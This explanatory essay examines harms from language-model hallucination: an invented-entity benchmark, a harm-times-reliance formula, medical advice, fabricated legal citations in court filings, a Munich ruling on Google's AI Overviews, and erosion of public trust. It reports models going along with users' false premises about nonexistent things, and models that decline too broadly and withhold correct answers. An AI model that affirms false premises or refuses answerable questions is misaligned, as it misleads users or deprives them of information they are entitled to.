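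The last remedy, giving a blank response on sensitive subjects, withholds correct answers along with false ones, and it withholds more correct ones as models become more accurate. It would be better to decline only when the model lacks the answer, but the model would have to detect when that is the case.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested that ability by asking about more than 60,000 things that do not exist. They built the names from parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a very large collection of text. Their hallucination rate uses yet another denominator, all queries, and counts every query the model did not decline, since any description of an invented thing must be false.

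Six widely used open models treated invented names as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant. The models often recognised an invented name but went along with a user who assumed it was real. Rates differed much more between models than between the two questions: Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 7.3% and Gemma 3-12B a rate of 73.3%. Larger models, reasoning models and models specialised in medicine or law were often no better at declining to answer than small general-purpose ones.

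Jung and Gonen also found that models that declined more often on invented things tended to decline more often on real ones. Some of the apparent caution is therefore a general reluctance to answer, which would deprive users of correct information. Most of the models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that newer models can combine broad knowledge with frequent abstention.

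### Is a model that is right 99% of the time more dangerous?

Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people are more likely to rely heavily on the more accurate model and so suffer more when it is wrong. They introduced the claim with "arguably" and cited no experiment for it.

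The claim is easier to judge as a product of four quantities:

harm = uses × error rate × share of errors acted on × severity

"Uses" is the number of questions people ask, and severity is the average damage when someone acts on a wrong answer. Raising accuracy from 50% to 99% cuts the error rate from 50% to 1%, a factor of 50. The more accurate model therefore does more total harm only if the product of the other three quantities is more than 50 times as large.

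A more accurate model could do more harm than a less accurate one if people use it more and trust it more. Suppose a person finds a poor model so unreliable that she asks it only 20 questions in a year. It gives 10 wrong answers, and she acts on 2 of them. With a better model, she asks 1,000 questions and believes every answer. It also gives 10 wrong answers, but she acts on all 10. If each mistake she acts on does the same damage, the better model has done five times as much harm.

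The result depends heavily on the growth in use. If she had asked the better model only 100 questions, it would have given one wrong answer and done half the harm of the poor model. The share of errors that people act on cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise fifty-fold only if it starts at 2% or less. In this example it starts at 20% and can rise at most fivefold, so use and severity together have to grow more than tenfold to make up the rest.

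The claim is much less plausible for a single question. The number of uses no longer matters, so the more accurate model is more dangerous only if trust and severity together rise by a factor of 50. Someone who has already decided to ask a medical question, and would treat either model's answer the same way, is far safer with the accurate one. The danger that Weidinger and colleagues describe comes mainly from people asking more questions, and more serious ones, once they trust a model.

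Users can be expected to develop that trust because an accurate model can answer many questions without a mistake. A model that is right half the time has only a 3% chance of answering five questions in a row correctly, so a user who can recognise errors will soon notice them. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 95% chance of answering all five correctly, and a 61% chance of making no mistake in 50 questions. These figures assume that errors are independent, but if errors cluster in certain subjects, a user may see none until she asks about one of those subjects. In their 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues raised a related worry that better output on some tasks may lead users to believe misinformation on others.

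Evidence that people accept wrong answers would not be enough to confirm the claim, and could even count against it. Jung and Gonen write that users tend to "blindly rely" on language models. If people already act on most of a poor model's answers, they can't trust a better model much more, and its lower error rate should reduce harm unless greater use or more harmful errors offset it. A proper test would give people models of different accuracy and measure how much they ask, what they ask about and how often they check the answers. An experiment with the same fixed questions for everyone would not measure growth in use, which matters most to the argument.

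The comparison between 50% and 99% also makes it seem that reliance must grow more than it has to for real models before total harm rises. On AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 answered about 39% of questions wrong in 2025, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 5% in 2026. The error rate fell by a factor of eight or nine, so a tenfold increase in use could cancel the gain. Between Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5.1, it fell by less than half, so a doubling of use would be enough. These rates are for difficult questions without search, but for any two models, a smaller improvement in accuracy means that a smaller increase in reliance can raise total harm.

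A rise in total harm would not show that people were worse off. In the example above, the person who asked 1,000 questions got 990 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, while the person with the poor model got 10 of each. The 2021 report's claim covers only the hazard, not the benefits. A full comparison would also need to count the mistakes people would have made without a model, for instance by guessing or trusting a bad website.

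The formula also shows that developers can improve more than accuracy. A clear warning about a doubtful answer reduces the share of errors that people act on, and declining to answer avoids the error. Both work best when the model uses them selectively. If every answer carries a warning, users can't tell from it which one in a hundred is wrong.

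## Harm in medicine and law, and to trust in shared information

An error rate measures how often a model's answers are wrong, but a false answer does damage only when somebody believes it or acts on it. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to study the steps between a false answer and the harm it causes, using misinformation as their example.

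Weidinger and her coauthors divide evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system produces, such as how many of its statements are false. The human interaction layer covers whether users believe false statements and who is most easily misled. The systemic impact layer covers wider effects, such as a fall in public trust in the media. These effects also depend on conditions outside the product, such as whether a country has fact-checkers and institutions that provide authoritative information.

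Results at one layer of evaluation do not automatically carry over to the next. A video of a cat scuba diving is false, but hardly anyone will believe it, so a count of false outputs can overstate the danger. In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations they knew of. Most concerned capability, and few examined users or society.

### Medicine

The 2021 report's evidence on medicine includes a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. It replied, "I think you should". For wrong dosages, Weidinger and her co-authors cited two papers from 2016 and 2018, before GPT-3 existed. The chatbot test shows that a model could give a potentially deadly answer, but it doesn't measure how often people receive such answers or follow them.

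A model's medical accuracy can differ widely from the results its users get. Suppose 100 people have symptoms that need emergency care, and 60 of them would call an ambulance without a chatbot's help. When given a full description of each case, the chatbot recommends an ambulance 90 times. But the people using it may leave out an important symptom, misread the advice or ignore it. If only 50 call, the chatbot has done harm despite being 90% accurate, but if 75 call, it has helped overall, even though some of its answers were dangerous.

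An experiment has to compare people randomly assigned to use a chatbot with people assigned not to, because those who choose to ask a chatbot may be less ill than others or may have no doctor to ask. Randomised studies with the general public, such as Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), therefore give more direct evidence about material harm than any score from testing a model without users.

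### Invented cases in court

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues expected false legal advice to cost people money or lead them to unknowingly break the law, for example by owning an illegal weapon. The best-documented legal harm has instead come from court filings in which lawyers and people representing themselves cited nonexistent cases generated by a model.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers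 and their firm $5,000 for failing to check the cases and for standing by them. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had recorded about 712 such decisions by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Courts had written about 90% of them that year. His page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 for late November.

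When the database held 1,600 examples from 35 countries, 1,116 of them (70%) were from the United States, according to Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*. American court records are easier to search, so the figures don't show that American lawyers are more careless than others.

Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. He leaves out mere allegations and cannot count fake citations that nobody noticed, so his total is a minimum for the number of incidents. It cannot be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI.

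The number of cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a drop of 19%. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, but some of it may disappear as he finds more cases. He added about 1,620 cases between the end of 2025 and late November 2026, but the quarterly figures for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth, add up to only 1,390. About 230 of the additions must therefore date from before 2026, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

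A fall in cases would be more impressive if use of AI were growing at the same time. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But summer associates are a small and unusual group, and most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves. Hicks notes that these people often turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer. They also have less training to help them spot an invented case.

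The harm to these users can be serious. In a Maine case from June 2023, the court dismissed the complaint of a person without a lawyer who had cited invented cases, and ordered them to pay legal fees. But false citations are not always the reason a case is lost. In Western Australia, an appeal court found that a self-represented man had cited fictitious authorities and that his appeal had no merit. Citizen Digital reports that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits.

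Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned that such filings also waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and may damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on fake opinions.

Tools made for lawyers still hallucinate, although many of them use retrieval. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 17–33% for such systems, citing a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. Newer tools may do better, but at those rates one would expect more than a few hundred court cases per quarter, unless users catch most of the mistakes or courts miss many of them.

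Hicks points to another kind of error, an argument that hurts the client but is hard to spot. A lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but that check won't catch a weak argument that cites a real case. A decline in invented cases therefore doesn't show that AI's legal work overall is getting safer.

Courts are also unusually good at revealing false citations, because the opposing side has a reason to check them and the judge publishes a decision. Someone who believes a chatbot's false claim that a weapon is legal may never discover the error, or may tell only the police about it. The harm that Weidinger and colleagues had in mind could therefore be common but rarely documented.

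### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

False output can also harm people and companies that never used the model. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted two related publishing companies an interim injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. When a user typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then confirmed the suspicion, describing subscription traps, frequent name changes, and unexpected bills for services such as business listings after phone calls that had never taken place.

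The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with that business. A model can make a similar mistake by combining sentences about Leila's car and Max's cat into "Leila owns a cat". In this case, though, the system had retrieved documents and showed the user links to them.

The publishers complained by email and through Google's online form on 2 February. A search eight days later still produced similar text. Google argued in court that it was only displaying other people's information, and that it would be liable only if it failed to act on notice of an obvious violation. German law treats search engines this way when they only list links. Vetrugno (2026), in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*, calls this indirect liability, whereas the Munich judges applied direct liability.

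The judges considered the overview to be Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, advised the user on what to do, and contained claims found in none of the linked sources. They also reasoned that search engines need special protection because people could not navigate the internet without them, whereas people can manage without AI summaries. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over the invented connection, because the linked websites had never asserted it.

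Google also said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true but rejected it as a defence. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. An overview makes a complete statement and gives no sign that it may be unreliable, so readers have little reason to check. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to verify every link. Their reasoning places the burden of checking on the company, which can compare a summary with its sources before showing it.

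The court could grant the injunction without finding fault, so it did not have to decide what Google knew or intended. That suits misinformation, which by definition is not meant to deceive. But the injunction only forbids Google to repeat the statements. To grant it, the judges had to decide whether the text violated the publishers' rights, not how many customers it had driven away, so the case establishes a harm to reputation without measuring it.

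The court rejected part of the publishers' request and ordered them to pay 20% of the court costs. The judges did not decide whether a company must check an AI statement before anyone complains, because the publishers had already complained. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google planned to challenge the decision. A Google spokesperson told the German broadcaster DW that the company invests heavily in the quality of its overviews.

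Willison (2026) quotes an argument for the court's approach. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so excusing the same mistakes by AI would reward companies for replacing the writers. Google told the court that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but it offered no evidence. A more likely drawback is that companies will show fewer summaries about named people and businesses, including accurate ones.

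### From false answers to distrust

Weidinger and colleagues feared in 2021 that misinformation would also damage society as a whole. In their account, false answers would leave individuals misinformed. As the number of misinformed people grew, distrust would spread and society would lose its shared basis for deciding what is true. Polarisation might also increase, and democratic decisions would eventually get worse. The group called what is at stake "epistemic security", a term from a 2020 paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues. It means, roughly, a society's ability to produce reliable information, share it and act on it.

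Researchers can most easily measure the start of this chain, as Full Fact did by questioning chatbots daily. False statements can also reach people who never asked a chatbot. Willison quotes a correction in which *The Times* admitted that a remark it had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre was an AI-generated summary of his views. A June 2026 post under Techdirt's *hallucinations* heading names five nonexistent people whom a news site had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. These incidents show one way errors spread, but not how much of the news contains them.

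Evidence that false answers produce false beliefs is harder to apply. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation, and an experiment in which AI-generated texts changed people's views on policy more than human texts did. These studies bear mainly on disinformation, because a text designed to persuade differs from an accidental mistake in an answer about voter ID. A change in someone's view on policy is also not necessarily a false belief.

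A chatbot's wrong answers can reduce trust in shared information in two ways. A person who believes a wrong answer trusts the chatbot too much, and she may lose trust in a newspaper or public body that contradicts the answer. If she instead discovers the mistake, she may start to doubt everything she reads. A more accurate model that people rely on heavily could cause less damage through errors that users notice but more through errors that they don't.

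Some loss of trust would also be healthy. If chatbots are often wrong about local rules, people should trust them less on that subject. But people may also stop believing reliable sources, or reject real evidence of wrongdoing as fake. Weidinger and colleagues also describe research in which labelling some content as false made people more inclined to believe unlabelled content, whether or not anyone had checked it.

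The evidence for the effect on society comes mostly from other technologies. The 2021 report cites research linking misinformation to a loss of trust in mainstream media. The 2023 paper cites a review that found both correlational and causal evidence linking digital media use to low political trust. Social media differ from chatbots in relevant ways. A social network shows people posts they did not ask for and lets them argue with each other, while a chatbot usually answers one person's question in private. But millions of people may ask the same model the same question and get the same mistake, which is less likely when they consult many different websites.

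Weidinger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure a loss of trust only after a system is in wide use. Even then, a survey showing a decline would not identify the cause, because scandals, wars and the economy also affect trust. A study they cite compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different access to an AI system. Researchers could compare trust in news in a similar way, before and after a chatbot became available in some places but not others. This would give much better evidence of the cause than a single national trend.

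The 2023 paper's clearest example of a wider effect is from May 2023, when an AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon and the US stock market briefly fell. The image passed through institutions that people rely on for facts, as the chain predicts. But it was not a chatbot's answer to an honest question, and a brief market fall does not show a lasting loss of trust. The 2021 report supports the last step, from distrust to worse democratic decisions, by argument and does not measure it for language models.

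### The case that the fears are overblown

Charlotin does not consider invented citations a serious problem, and he told Robert that the number of cases is fairly small. More than 2,300 cases worldwide in about three and a half years is few compared with the volume of work that courts handle. His judgement is more persuasive about fake citations that reach a judge than about false legal advice in general, which his database does not cover.

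A broader objection is that false information was already plentiful before language models and people have limited time to read it, so more of it need not lead them to believe more falsehoods. This is a good reply to the fear that AI will flood the internet with fake articles, since most of them may go unread. It is a weaker reply to the danger of chatbots giving wrong answers, because people who ask a question want the answer and will probably read it.

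The stronger reply is that a chatbot with occasional errors could leave people better informed if they would otherwise have relied on rumours or a misleading website. It might even correct a false belief they already held. In Full Fact's test, a user who had heard one of the false claims behind the more sensitive questions would not have had it confirmed. But that result concerns only the first layer. To find out whether people change their minds, and whether the change lasts, researchers have to ask about their beliefs before the conversation and again some weeks later.
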